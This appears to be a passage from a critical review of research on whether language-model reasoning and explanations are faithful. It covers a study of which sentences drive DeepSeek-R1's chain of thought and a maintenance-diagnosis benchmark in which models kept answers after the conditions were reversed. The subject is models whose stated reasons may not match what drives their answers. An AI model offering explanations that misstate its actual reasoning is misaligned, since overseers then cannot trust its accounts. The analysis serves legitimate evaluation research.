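The paper's example makes the result look less alarming. James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the problem is to find his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer among the four options is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," but a sensible reader might well choose the option that says each sprint is 60 m.

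The test measures what determined the next sentence and doesn't check the final answer, which explains both facts. Removing the sentence about 60 meters changes nothing because the model can still read the distance in the problem. When the filler phrase is removed, the model instead writes "So first, maybe I should find", but it may well state the distance one sentence later and reach the same total.

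The method also can't include the sentence just before the target as an option, because removing it would only make the model write that sentence again. A reader would often choose that sentence most naturally.

Other questions were similar. After working out that 16 glasses cost $64, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this depended on a calculation of the discount, but it depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." A reader wouldn't guess that such a phrase could determine whether the model stopped to check its work. But a doctor reading a diagnosis wants to know which findings it depended on, and doing badly on these questions doesn't show that she would get that wrong.

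Levy and colleagues describe the failure as universal because education, technical background and experience with AI made no difference. But their participants were university graduates recruited online, not specialists in reading model output. Researchers who had spent months removing steps from chains of thought might have learned what effect phrases like "let me break this down" have. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary readers can't reconstruct how one sentence led to another. To find out whether experts can, someone would have to test them, preferably on whether removing a step changes the answer.

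### Approved explanations and reversed conditions

*DiagnosticIQ*, by De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), did consult specialists. The benchmark covers the maintenance of equipment such as boilers and chillers, and is built from 118 rules that engineers wrote. Each question describes a machine's readings and asks for the likely cause or the right action.

Five experts rated 27 explanations by Mistral Large from 0 to 10 on whether they cited the right principles and matched how a technician would reason. Most ratings were favorable, but agreement between pairs of experts was low. Their weighted kappas, which count large disagreements more heavily, ranged from 0.22 to 0.28.

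In one case, a chiller was switched off but had drawn more than 5 kilowatts for three hours. Mistral Large said that an oil heater was probably using the power, and an expert scored its explanation 10. In another, a pump's motor had been running at its daily average speed while the pressure was well off target. The model treated the steady speed as a sign of normal operation and blamed the pressure sensors. This matched the answer key, but the expert scored the explanation 2, because the speed should have been changing and its steadiness was the fault. So experts do notice bad reasons behind correct answers, which a test of soundness requires.

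A separate test reversed the comparisons in the readings, so "more than 5 kilowatts" would become "less than 5 kilowatts", and added the option "None of the above". After these changes, the original answer should no longer follow.

| Model | Kept the original answer | Chose "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.4% | 20.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 50.2% | 15.5% |
| Mistral Small | 48.8% | 16.6% |

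The experts rated Mistral Large, which isn't among the eight models that took the reversal test, so De Silva and colleagues' results can't show whether the experts approved reasoning the model wasn't using. Mistral Large might have done poorly on the test too, since its smaller relatives did.

They also say that Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model on the benchmark, had the strongest tendency to keep its old answers. The raw figures support this, but Opus also had more correct answers to keep. On the ordinary questions, it chose the correct answer 77.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for Mistral Medium and 60.2% for Mistral Small. Dividing each model's reversed figure by its ordinary one gives about 0.82, 0.82 and 0.81. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions may not correspond exactly, but it gives no sign that the more accurate model had a stronger tendency to keep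 its answers.

Keeping the old answer may not always be a mistake either. A faulty sensor can read too high or too low, so reversing a reading won't necessarily rule out a sensor fault. De Silva and colleagues checked the reversed questions by hand, which should have removed the worst cases. Some models may also avoid "None of the above", so it would help to know how often they choose it in the original questions.

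Even so, on a large share of the questions, the models did not respond to changes that should have mattered. A favorable expert rating couldn't have revealed this, because the experts saw an explanation for only one set of readings. Testing whether the chiller explanation that scored 10 was also faithful would require giving Mistral Large the same case with the chiller drawing less than 5 kilowatts and checking whether it still named the oil heater as the cause.
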